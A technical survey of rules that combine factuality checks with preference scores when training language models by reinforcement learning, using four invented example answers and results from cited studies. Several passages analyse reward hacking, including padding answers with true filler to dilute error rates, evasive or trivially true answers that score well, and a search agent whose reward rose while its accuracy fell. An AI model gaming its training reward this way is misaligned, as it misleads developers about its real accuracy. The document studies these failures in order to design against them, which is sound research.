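The larger scoring model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may make some of the same errors. The paper mentions factuality as a property one might want to include, but its experiments did not test it.

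### Independence in long answers

The independence assumption concerns the judgments of a single answer. The error-rich answer B has thirty claims, three of them unsupported, and the assumption holds for B if one judgment of that fixed text would not help to predict the other. Added detail makes an answer look better and also gives it more chances to be wrong, but this pattern across different answers does not by itself break the assumption.

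When a program checks the claims, its verdict depends on the text and the evidence. The verdict may still vary randomly between runs because the program may extract slightly different claims each time, but this variation is unrelated to the preference model.

The independence assumption is less reliable with human judges. Suppose half the raters know the subject and would approve an answer's accuracy and its overall quality with independent probabilities of 0.2 each, while the other half would approve each with probability 0.9. Both properties then have an approval rate of 55%, and multiplying gives about 30%. But a randomly chosen rater has a 42.5% chance of approving both, because the same people tend to approve or reject on both counts. If the preference judge also marks answers down for errors, the same error lowers both terms. Chen and colleagues reduced this overlap by telling their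 judge not to verify facts.

Bias in the preference model is probably a bigger problem than dependence. If the model overestimates P(good) for confident, detailed answers, it favors answers that are likely to contain errors. Multiplying probabilities doesn't correct this bias, but it limits the damage because the preference term cannot rise above zero.

### Choosing the reference level

The log-sigmoid sum has no weights to tune, but the reference levels also affect how much each property counts. If the reference for one property is low, most answers score well above it and training concentrates on the other property. If the reference is too high, the curve is nearly straight and the transformation has almost no effect.

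For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per question from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. They lowered this to the 75th percentile when training on both properties together. They also tried a reference of zero for every question, which did worse than no transformation. A Bradley–Terry score of zero can be hard to reach on one question and easy on another.

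Factual precision has the same meaning for every question, so a developer could choose a fixed reference such as 95%. But precision is not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so someone must also decide how steeply P(good) should rise with it. The table below shows the probability that each of the four invented answers is good on both properties. To set the steepness, it multiplies precision by 20 and the preference score q by 10, with a reference of 0.5 for q. A plain sum with these scales is the earlier sum with w = 0.5, at which A and B tie.

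| Reference precision | A, accurate | B, rich with errors | C, evasive | D, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With the factual reference at 80%, A and B are both well above it, so B wins because of its higher quality. At 95%, B falls short and A wins by two to one. D scores low in both cases because its perfect precision cannot make up for its low q.

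A fixed reference works poorly when questions differ in difficulty. If the model's best attempts at an obscure question are 60% precise, a 95% reference puts all of them on the nearly straight part of the curve. A reference based on the starting model's own answers would adapt to the question, as the reference in Chen and colleagues' quality verdict does, but an answer with four false claims in ten might then count as good. A refusal, which Wang and colleagues used as the reference for harmlessness, would be too strict. It contains no false claims, so any answer with a single error would probably lose to it.

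### Two later variants

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar curve from economics. Below a threshold the penalty is steep, and above it each further gain adds less. In the paper's best version, a score x points below the threshold becomes −2x, and a score x points above it becomes log(1 + x). Unlike the log-sigmoid, this logarithm has no upper limit, so a high enough score can still make up for a poor one.

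They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a reward that applied the curve only to the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a model trained on a plain sum of the two scores. Excluding ties, it rated them less harmful in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. Removing the steep penalty made the trained model much less helpful because it started to avoid answering questions, while flattening the gains above the threshold made little difference. They did not test factuality either.

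*Baichuan-M3*, a medical model, does use a curved rule for factual claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a reward of the form

r = t − g(t)·e, with g(t) = σ(50·(t − 0.85))

Here t is the medical answer's quality score, and e is the share of its claims that evidence refutes or leaves uncertain, with more weight on central claims. The factor g is close to zero when t is below 0.75 and close to one when t is above 0.95. The developers wanted the model to learn medical reasoning first, without a penalty that might push it towards short, cautious answers.

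Unlike a conjunction, this rule barely penalizes errors in weak answers. It can also reduce the reward when an answer's quality improves. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims lack support, raising its quality from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers its reward from about 0.75 to 0.65. The model gets a higher reward for leaving such an answer mediocre, unless it can also fix the unsupported claims.

### A limit on the average error rate

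With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable error rate instead of a weight or a curve. Let e = 1 − S/T be the share of an answer's claims that lack support, and let ε be the highest acceptable average. The task is then to

maximize E[q] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[e] ≤ ε

The standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

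L = E[q] − λ·(E[e] − ε) − β · KL = E[q − λe] + λε − β · KL

The term λε is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on the model's update. What remains is the reward q − λe. Since e = 1 − S/T, this is a weighted sum of preference and precision, equivalent to the earlier formula with w = 1/λ. The difference is that λ changes after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(ē − ε))

Here ē is the batch's average error rate and η is a step size. With a limit of 5%, a batch error rate of 15% and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. λ keeps rising while the error rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this scheme to language models, using a learned harm score instead of the error rate. It alternates between updating the model and updating λ, and uses a moving average of the harm score to smooth noise between batches.

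If the preference scores were ten times larger, λ would have to rise further to have the same effect, but the developer's error limit would stay the same. Misjudging the scale of the scores therefore matters less than it does with a fixed weight.

In theory, a constraint gives the same result as a well-chosen weighted sum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that solving the constrained problem reduces to finding the right λ, provided there is a KL penalty and some model can meet the limit with a margin. The proof covers all possible output distributions, so the result may not hold exactly for a real network. But it implies that a constraint cannot remove compensation within an answer, because enough extra quality still offsets an error at the final λ.

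The condition that some model can meet the limit also offers little protection, because a model that says almost nothing can usually meet it. If the model doesn't know enough to write A, then as λ rises, the padded D and the evasive C eventually score higher than B, just as they do with a very small w in a weighted sum. An error limit far too strict for what the model knows would therefore push it towards C or D.

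One way to choose a limit is to find the point where a reward stops being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements a method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) for doing this. The method trains models against a reward, plots the results against a more trusted measure of quality, and stops raising the reward when quality begins to suffer. Wang and colleagues note that this requires the trusted measure. For factuality, a developer could tighten the error limit in steps and watch for when human readers start to find the answers less useful.

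### Accurate answers can offset inaccurate ones

A limit on the average error rate does not protect the reader of any particular answer. If the limit is 5%, a model that writes A for one question and B for the next meets it exactly, even though a tenth of B's claims are unsupported. C and D offset B just as well as A does, since their error rates are also zero. Pooling the claims of all answers doesn't solve this. A and B together have 3 unsupported claims out of 42, or 7%, which breaks the limit, but D and B have 3 out of 70, or 4%, which meets it. Pooling would therefore encourage the model to pad its answers.

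Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the same problem "safety compensation". In their example, two answers have harm scores of −10 and +5, so their average is below the limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with the *Safe RLHF* method, the average harm score fell to −6.9, but only 77% of the answers were within the limit. Their alternative penalizes each answer only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit, so an extremely safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. This raised the share of safe answers to 91%. It also left helpfulness slightly above the starting model's, whereas limiting the average had lowered it.

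This can happen less with error rates than with harm scores, because error rates cannot go below zero. If the average is at most 5%, no more than half of the answers can have an error rate of 10% or higher, and no more than one in twenty can be entirely false. That may still be too many for medical advice. Applied to factuality, the alternative would use the reward q − λ·max(0, e − ε), under which B loses 0.05λ and the other three answers lose nothing.

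A developer can also limit how often answers fail, for example by allowing at most one answer in ten to have more than 5% unsupported claims. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) state their limits this way in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Such a rate is easy to understand, but an answer with 6% unsupported claims counts the same as one that is mostly false. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two other replacements for a limit on the average: a guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence, and a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores.

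With GRPO, Girgis and colleagues standardize each score separately before applying the multipliers, as *GDPO* does before applying fixed weights. Otherwise, raising one multiplier would change the influence of every other term. Standardizing separately kept models closer to their constraint limits without hurting performance in a simple grid game, a driving simulation and mathematics problems.

### The closest tests on factual claims

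Few studies directly test constraints on long factual answers. The closest is *Faithful GRPO*, in which Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. Ordinary training on correct answers had made the model's written reasoning worse. The reasoning contradicted the final answer in 26% of cases, and about a quarter of its statements about the image were wrong.

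They therefore maximized correct answers subject to three minimum averages, one of which required 95% of the statements about the image to be accurate. A second model checked these statements sentence by sentence, much as a factuality checker would. On test questions, statement accuracy rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, contradictions fell to 1.7%, and correct answers rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. Statement accuracy was still well short of the 95% target, though the final tests used a different judge from the one used in training.

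Most of the benefit came without adapting the weights. With all three weights fixed at 1 and each score standardized separately, contradictions fell to 1.1% and correct answers reached 66.3%. Adapting the weights raised correct answers by less than a percentage point and slightly increased contradictions. A developer with reasonable fixed weights might gain little from adapting them.

Kancheti and colleagues counted only correct answers towards the limits on consistency and accurate statements, because otherwise the model could have met those limits with coherent but wrong answers. The same approach would be useful for factuality. A factual constraint could count only answers that a judge finds acceptable, so that C and D would no longer help to offset B.

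Constraints have also failed, as when a Lagrangian rule collapsed in the mathematics experiments of *Multi-Reward Hacking* by Li and colleagues. Other work on factuality uses constraints for a different purpose or only in name. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to train a detector of false statements, not a model that writes answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues at Baidu, describes its goal as a constraint: state as many known facts as possible and nothing outside the base model's knowledge. Its reward, however, is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so no multiplier rises when the model breaks the constraint.

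## Gates and caps

Gates and caps apply the factual condition to each answer separately, unlike a limit on the average error rate, so an answer with an error loses some or all of its own preference reward. Researchers use "gating" for at least four formulas, which rank answers quite differently.

In the definitions below, P is factual precision and q is the preference score. F is 1 if the checker finds no unsupported claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

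- **Product:** r = P·q
- **Hard gate:** r = F·q, which is q if the checker finds no error and 0 if it finds one
- **Cap:** r = q if F = 1, and the smaller of q and a fixed limit c if F = 0
- **Anchored gate:** r = F·(1 + λq)/(1 + λ), which gives every answer that passes at least 1/(1 + λ) and adds preference credit on top

The table applies them to the four invented answers, with c = 0.5 and λ = 1. The last column lists the answers that score above the mean of the four, because GRPO makes those more probable.

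| Rule | A, accurate | B, rich with errors | C, evasive | D, padded | Order | Above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.20 | B, A, D, C | B, A |
| Hard gate | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A, D, C, B | A |
| Cap | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A, B, D, C | A, B |
| Anchored gate | 0.80 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | A, D, C, B | A, D, C |

The product still ranks B first. B's three errors reduce its preference score by a tenth, which is less than its lead over A in quality. B could have seven unsupported claims out of thirty and still beat A. With a product, an answer with no supported claims gets zero however well it reads, whereas a weighted sum would still give it w·q. Otherwise, higher quality can still offset more errors, because the product discounts the preference score without capping it.

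The hard gate ranks A first, but it also ranks the single safe sentence and the padded answer above an answer with 27 true claims. This does little harm as long as the model sometimes produces an answer like A, because C and D are then below the mean. If the group contains only B, C and D, the mean is 0.1 and training makes only D more probable.

A harsher penalty can backfire. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a reward for a forecasting agent in which each segment of the agent's work earns its quality score if it is valid, and −1 if it contains a fatal error such as a fabricated fact. Under that rule, B would get −1 instead of 0, which would lower the mean of the four answers from 0.225 to −0.025. C and D would then be above the mean, so training would reinforce them along with A.

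With a cap, the order depends on c. Any c between D's preference score of 0.2 and A's of 0.6 gives the sensible order A, B, D, C. At c = 0.7 B leads again, and at c = 0.15 it drops below D. The developer therefore needs to know roughly what score the judge gives a typical accurate answer. A cap also gives no credit for fixing only some of an answer's errors. B gets 0.5 whether it has one error, three or thirty, as long as its preference score stays above 0.5. *MetaRubric* (2026) grades answers against a checklist and caps the credit for each item according to how fully the answer covers it and how well the evidence supports what the answer says about it. An error then affects only the items it concerns.

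The anchored gate approaches the hard gate as λ grows. At λ = 0 it is an all-or-nothing factuality reward like the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. In between, it gives an answer some reward just for passing, which is why C gets 0.55 in the table. C drops below the group's mean only when λ exceeds 2, and D only when λ exceeds 10. Li and colleagues' gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking* follows the same principle, counting secondary rewards only when the answer satisfies a chosen primary one. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) use a similar rule for reasoning about images. A correct final answer earns 0.25, and only then can the intermediate steps earn up to about 0.86 more.

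### Why long answers fail more often

Any rule that depends on F treats long answers more harshly than short ones, even when every claim is true. Suppose the checker wrongly flags each true claim with probability f, independently of the others. An answer with T true claims then passes with probability

(1 − f)^T

With f = 3%, an answer with one claim passes 97% of the time, one with 12 claims 69%, and one with 40 claims 30%. The chance of passing falls below one half at 23 claims.

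Each additional true claim multiplies the chance of passing by 0.97. Under a hard gate, it raises the expected reward only if it raises q by more than 3.1%, which for A means going from 0.60 to about 0.62. A useful detail that barely raises the judge's score would therefore lower the expected reward. Under the product rule, the same claim leaves expected precision at 97%, so adding it carries no penalty. Even with a perfect checker, a claim that the model has a 95% chance of getting right must raise q by more than 5.3% to raise the expected reward under the hard gate.

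False flags hurt the anchored gate most. At f = 3% and λ = 1, A's expected reward falls from 0.80 to 0.56, while C's falls only from 0.55 to 0.53. Above a false-flag rate of 3.3%, the evasive answer earns more on average than the accurate one. With the hard gate this happens only above 15%, because C gets so little for passing. With the cap it never happens. A false flag lowers A's reward by only 0.1, so A's expected reward at f = 3% is still 0.57.

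A false-flag rate of 3% is not pessimistic. Measured against human labels, about a third of VeriScore's rejections were wrong. If a checker with that record rejects one claim in ten, it wrongly flags almost 4% of the true claims. But the independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If false flags cluster in a few answers, perhaps because the search engine finds little about an obscure person, more of the other answers pass than the formula predicts.

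The effect of a hard gate also depends on the checker. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent and had four language models judge the same replies for unsupported statements and broken rules. GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% of the replies and Kimi K3 flagged 1.5%. A hard gate using GPT-5.2 would have zeroed the reward for about six times as many replies as one using Kimi K3.

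Training on a strict factual condition shortens answers in practice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave two small open models a reward of 1 if no sentence in the answer was unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41% for Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 51% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to 8.6 for the DeepSeek model. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones.

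Wang and colleagues also tried a softer reward that gave a weight of 0.5 to the same strict condition, 0.4 to coverage of a checklist of key points and 0.1 to a judge's verdict. Qwen's answers grew to 24.9 factual sentences, and 27% of the answers were fully supported. The DeepSeek model's answers had 17.8 sentences, and 38% of the answers were fully supported. Wang and colleagues conclude that multiplicative gates share the weakness of the strict reward, but they report no results for one. Their experiment is evidence against a strict condition with no credit for content. A hard gate that also rewards quality might do better, since its reward for a passing answer rises with q.

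### When every sampled answer fails

If every sampled answer contains an error, a hard or anchored gate gives all of them zero, so every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. When each answer passes with probability p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability

(1 − p)^G

| Chance that one answer passes | All fail, group of 4 | All fail, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
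| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% |

The last row is optimistic for small models writing long answers. Chen and colleagues' untrained model made about 22 unsupported claims per answer, so nearly every group would have failed. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, fewer than 1% of the biographies that Qwen3-4B wrote from memory were fully supported, whichever reward it was trained with. The questions that lose their signal are also those where the model has the most errors to correct.

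*StructReward* leaves out groups whose rewards are almost identical. This prevents division by a tiny standard deviation from turning noise into large updates, but it doesn't teach the model how to answer those questions. A cap keeps some signal in groups where every answer fails, because answers with a preference score below c still differ. But that signal comes only from the judge, so training would favor the better-written of two inaccurate answers regardless of how inaccurate each is.

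One remedy is to tolerate a fixed number of errors. If the gate allows one flagged claim and the checker wrongly flags 3% of true claims, an answer with 12 true claims passes 95% of the time and one with 40 passes 66% of the time. B, with three errors, still fails. However, an answer with one real error earns as much as an answer with none.

A precision threshold allows more flagged claims in longer answers. If the gate requires 90%, a 40-claim answer may contain four flagged claims and almost always passes. A nine-claim answer may contain none, since one flag would lower its precision to 89%, and it passes only 76% of the time. The threshold can therefore reverse the length effect. It also encourages padding. B could pass a 95% threshold without correcting anything by adding thirty true filler claims, because 57 of its 60 claims would then be supported. *Baichuan-M3* warns about this dilution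 in long medical answers, where correct but low-value statements lower the measured error rate.

### Critical errors and minor ones

A wrong drug dose and a misspelled middle name both set F to 0. Severity weights distinguish such errors, and the most developed examples come from rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a given question should and should not contain. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give essential items a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and common mistakes, or "pitfalls", −1 or −2.

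Under those instructions, an answer that lacks an essential item is invalid. But if a program simply adds the weights, such an answer can recover the five lost points with one important item and one optional one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a veto to prevent this. The reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if the answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. Allowing one partly met essential item makes the veto a little less sensitive to a harsh judge. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto for mistakes instead of omissions. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric.

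Both methods are precedents for a factual veto, but they train models to reason about images, so they don't test a veto on long text. Yu and colleagues improved average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points over training on final answers alone, but they changed several other things at the same time and did not test the veto separately. When they tested their scoring model on responses written to fool it, it wrongly gave credit in 18% of cases. A model in training could learn to exploit such mistakes, and a veto offers no protection against errors the checker misses.

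The customer-support study by Stoianov and colleagues gives more direct evidence on severity weights. The agent answers questions about a referral program by looking up rules and customer records. The researchers varied the reward and measured how many of the agent's written replies made an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. They also measured how often the agent addressed the customer's need, and how often it replied in writing instead of asking a question or handing the case to a person.

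| Basic reward | Penalty | Replies with errors | Need addressed | Written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | none | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1 | compliance factor | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Product | compliance factor | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Product | weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |

F1 here combines precision with coverage, the share of a human operator's verified claims that also appear in the agent's reply. The product reward is precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage), which gives an accurate reply some credit even if it covers none of those claims but is zero when precision is zero. All four rewards also include a small bonus for looking things up.

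The compliance factor that Stoianov and colleagues call a "rulebook gate" is another discount. It multiplies the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a judge's score for following the rules, so a reply that breaks all of them still keeps 40% of its reward. Even so, it cut the share of replies with errors by more than a third, and the agent replied in writing more often. Part of the drop in errors is expected, because the error measure counts the rule violations that the factor penalizes.

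For the last row, professional reviewers went through 674 replies, and the researchers turned the recurring mistakes into yes-or-no checks. They kept ten checks that the agent failed often and human operators failed significantly less often, such as one for confusing the inviter with the invited friend. They gave each check a severity weight between 0.1 and 0.5 and added a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. The agent then made fewer errors and addressed more needs, but the severity weights may explain only part of the improvement because the penalty was added at the same time.

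In the comparison of the judge with human reviewers, 67 of the 291 disagreements concerned additions that the agent's evidence did not support but that the reviewers considered harmless. A hard gate would have been too strict with those replies, giving them no reward.

### Smooth gates

A smooth gate replaces F with a curve that rises from zero towards one as accuracy improves, so an answer with fewer errors scores higher even if some remain. The curve's shape determines whether it acts like a gate or a discount.

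*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes replacing a summed reward with a smooth gate. The task was to answer short factual questions using a search tool. The first reward added five terms: a correctness score s for word overlap with the known answer, a bonus for using the retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, while exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the maximum answer length.

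The replacement pays for the other four terms only in proportion to correctness:

r = s + s·σ(s)·(the other four terms)

Here σ is the logistic function used earlier. The factor s·σ(s) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.05 at s = 0.1, 0.31 at s = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. It therefore removes any gain from looking well researched when the answer is wrong, and keeps part of that gain when the answer is nearly correct.

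Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. Training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, and a gate with constant weights did worst of the four alternatives tested. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. If correctness is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate stays shut, so Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

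These were short answers with a known solution, and the same curve would be too gentle for long ones. Applied to precision, it gives 0.73 for A and 0.64 for B. Multiplying these values by the preference scores gives 0.44 for A and 0.51 for B, so B again ranks first. With a steeper curve, such as σ(20·(P − 0.95)), the products are 0.44 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.15 for D and 0.07 for C, the same order as under the cap.

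A steep curve brings back the problem of failing groups. It gives answers with 50% to 60% precision values below 0.001. With Dr. GRPO, the model would learn almost nothing from these answers, while the original GRPO would magnify the tiny differences between them along with any noise in the checker. Centering the curve on the precision the model can currently achieve would avoid both problems, but the curve would have to be moved as the model improves.

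### A gate and a sum compared on factual grounding

The closest comparison of a gate with a weighted sum on factual accuracy comes from the Chinese platform RedNote, whose search assistant writes answers from retrieved posts and web pages. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, divided their scores into basic requirements and measures of usefulness. The requirements cover invented claims, contradictions and formatting, and the usefulness measures include relevance, variety and conciseness. Their reward multiplies the two parts:

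r = U · [ (s_1 + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

U is the weighted average of the usefulness scores. Each s is a basic requirement's score between 0 and 1, m is the number of requirements, and δ is 0.01. Without δ, a zero on any one requirement would make the whole reward zero, and the reward would change extremely steeply as that score approached zero.

The m-th root makes this gate more lenient as the number of requirements grows. An answer that scores zero on invented claims keeps about 1% of the reward if that is the only requirement, but 46% if there are five others and it scores perfectly on them. Adding a check on grammar or formatting would therefore weaken the penalty for invented facts. A developer who wants a strict factual gate could keep the factual score outside the root.

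Wu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with this reward and with a plain weighted sum of the same scores. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | Before this training | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of invented claims | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic answer quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Correct format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Good use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
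| Conciseness and usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate reduced the shortfall on invented claims from 2.9 to 1.6 points. It also improved usefulness, where one might expect a sum to do better, and did slightly worse only on basic answer quality. The training curves suggest a possible explanation. The gated model first reached high scores on the requirements and then improved on richness and variety, while the model trained on the sum sometimes lost accuracy in exchange for a small gain elsewhere.

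The scores come from the same reward system that trained the models, so they could partly reflect optimization for that system rather than better answers. However, in a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries, human experts preferred the gated model to the alternatives. In a live test on the platform, the gated model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% relative to the existing model, but the test did not include the weighted sum. The models also answer from supplied documents, which makes errors easier to avoid than when they answer from memory.

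### Products and thresholds in length control

Another comparison separates smooth rules from thresholds, although it concerns length and not factuality. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted to stop models from writing ever longer answers during training. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the quality reward R by a length factor:

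r = R·L, with L = 1/(1 + α · length / average length in the group)

In a sum such as R + λL, a model can always gain reward by writing less, even if the answer is bad. In the product, a change in L changes the reward by R times as much, so brevity adds little when quality is low. The rule P·q works the same way. A 0.1 drop in precision lowers the reward for B by 0.08 but for the padded answer D by only 0.02, so a product penalizes inaccuracy least when the answer is already poor.

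Training Qwen3-8B for conversation with ordinary GRPO raised its score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of difficult user requests, from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled its average answer length to 2,343 tokens. Using the product as the reward raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, almost exactly the length before training.

They then replaced the product with a gated sum, which subtracts a length penalty only when quality exceeds a threshold. The two rules are identical if R can only be 0 or 1. With continuous scores, every threshold they tried led to a lower quality reward than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the untrained model's.

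Li and colleagues attribute the thresholds' failure to the sudden drop in reward, which is a plausible but incomplete explanation. In their conversation runs α was only 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost about 0.1% of its reward. If the threshold runs used the same α, the drop was equally small and could matter only in groups where the quality scores were almost equal. A hard factual gate cuts the reward much further, from q to zero, but it withholds credit from inaccurate answers instead of penalizing good ones. The thresholds' failure is a reason to test a smooth factual gate alongside a hard one, but we can't predict from the length experiment which would work better.

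## All-or-nothing factuality rewards

A gate still needs a preference score to rank the answers that pass. An all-or-nothing factuality reward omits that score and gives every passing answer the same reward, regardless of quality. The KL penalty protects quality instead, by keeping the trained model close to a reference model that already writes reasonably well.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025, later at ICML 2026) tested this idea under the name binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

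### Checking the whole answer at once

The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4.1 to select those that call for checkable facts. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages per prompt from a Google search and dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages of about 512 tokens from the saved pages. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then read the prompt, the passages and the whole answer, and returned a 0 or a 1 without a separate step for extracting claims.

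Under the checker's instructions, a statement is an error only if the passages contradict it, as they might a wrong date or name. A statement that the passages don't mention passes, and so does an answer that leaves out important things. The gates discussed earlier were stricter, because a single unsupported claim set F to 0. Suppose the three unsupported claims in B, the error-rich answer, are all false, and the passages contradict each one independently with probability 0.5. B then fails 87.5% of the time, but only 49% of the time if the probability is 0.2.

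This leniency protects obscure true claims, which VeriScore often rejects for lack of evidence. It also lets through false claims that the passages don't address. False claims on side topics are especially likely to get through, because the researchers saved the pages before the model wrote anything.

Each training step used 16 prompts with eight sampled answers per prompt, and training usually ran for 2,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with two other rewards, a continuous VeriScore reward and a language model's overall judgment. They stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps to keep general ability from deteriorating. Longer training might have reduced the VeriScore model's errors further, but it would probably have lowered quality more too.

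### Results on Qwen3-8B

In the table, the hallucination rate is the percentage of claims in an answer that the evidence does not support. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about people, places and other real things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's, with a correction for length.

| Training | Hallucination, biographies | Hallucination, WildHallucinations | Average of the two | AlpacaEval |
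|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Imitating high-VeriScore answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs chosen by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Judge alone | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Continuous VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR removed slightly more errors than the continuous VeriScore reward, but nearly all of that advantage came from biographies, and the two were practically tied on WildHallucinations. They differed more in quality. The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while the Binary RAR model lost 0.8. According to the researchers, the VeriScore model had learned to write general, trivially true statements instead of informative details.

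Training on the judge's score alone increased errors and barely changed AlpacaEval results. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by just 0.1.

The biographies also show how the model cut its errors. Before training, the average biography contained 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. After Binary RAR, it contained 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. The model dropped about 16 wrong claims per biography but only 0.2 correct ones. Shortening the answers at random would have removed correct and incorrect claims in proportion, so the model must have had some ability to distinguish doubtful claims from the rest.

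On questions with a short answer, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for both "I don't know" and a correct answer. Although a model could earn the maximum reward by never answering, the trained model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

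The model mostly kept its other abilities. Its average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2, although its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped by two points. Results were similar for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose average hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% and whose AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0.

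### Why the KL penalty is essential

Of the four invented answers, A, C and D all earn 1, and B earns 0 if the checker catches any of its errors. The group's mean is then 0.75, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives A, C and D an advantage of 0.25 each. Training therefore reinforces the single safe sentence and the padded answer as strongly as the accurate one. Without a KL penalty, a model that always wrote C would have a perfect score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that with β = 0 the objective contains no reference to the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training doesn't exercise.

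With a KL penalty, the best possible model, π*, again gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β), as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes for rewards of 0 or 1. Every passing answer has r = 1 and so gets the same factor, which keeps the odds between any two passing answers the same as in the reference model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* likewise proves that the method makes answers with errors less probable while preserving the distribution of error-free ones.

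Suppose the reference model writes A 30% of the time, B 60%, C 2% and D 8%. With a small β, B almost disappears and the others grow in proportion, to 75% for A, 5% for C and 20% for D. A is still fifteen times as likely as C, even though both get the same reward.

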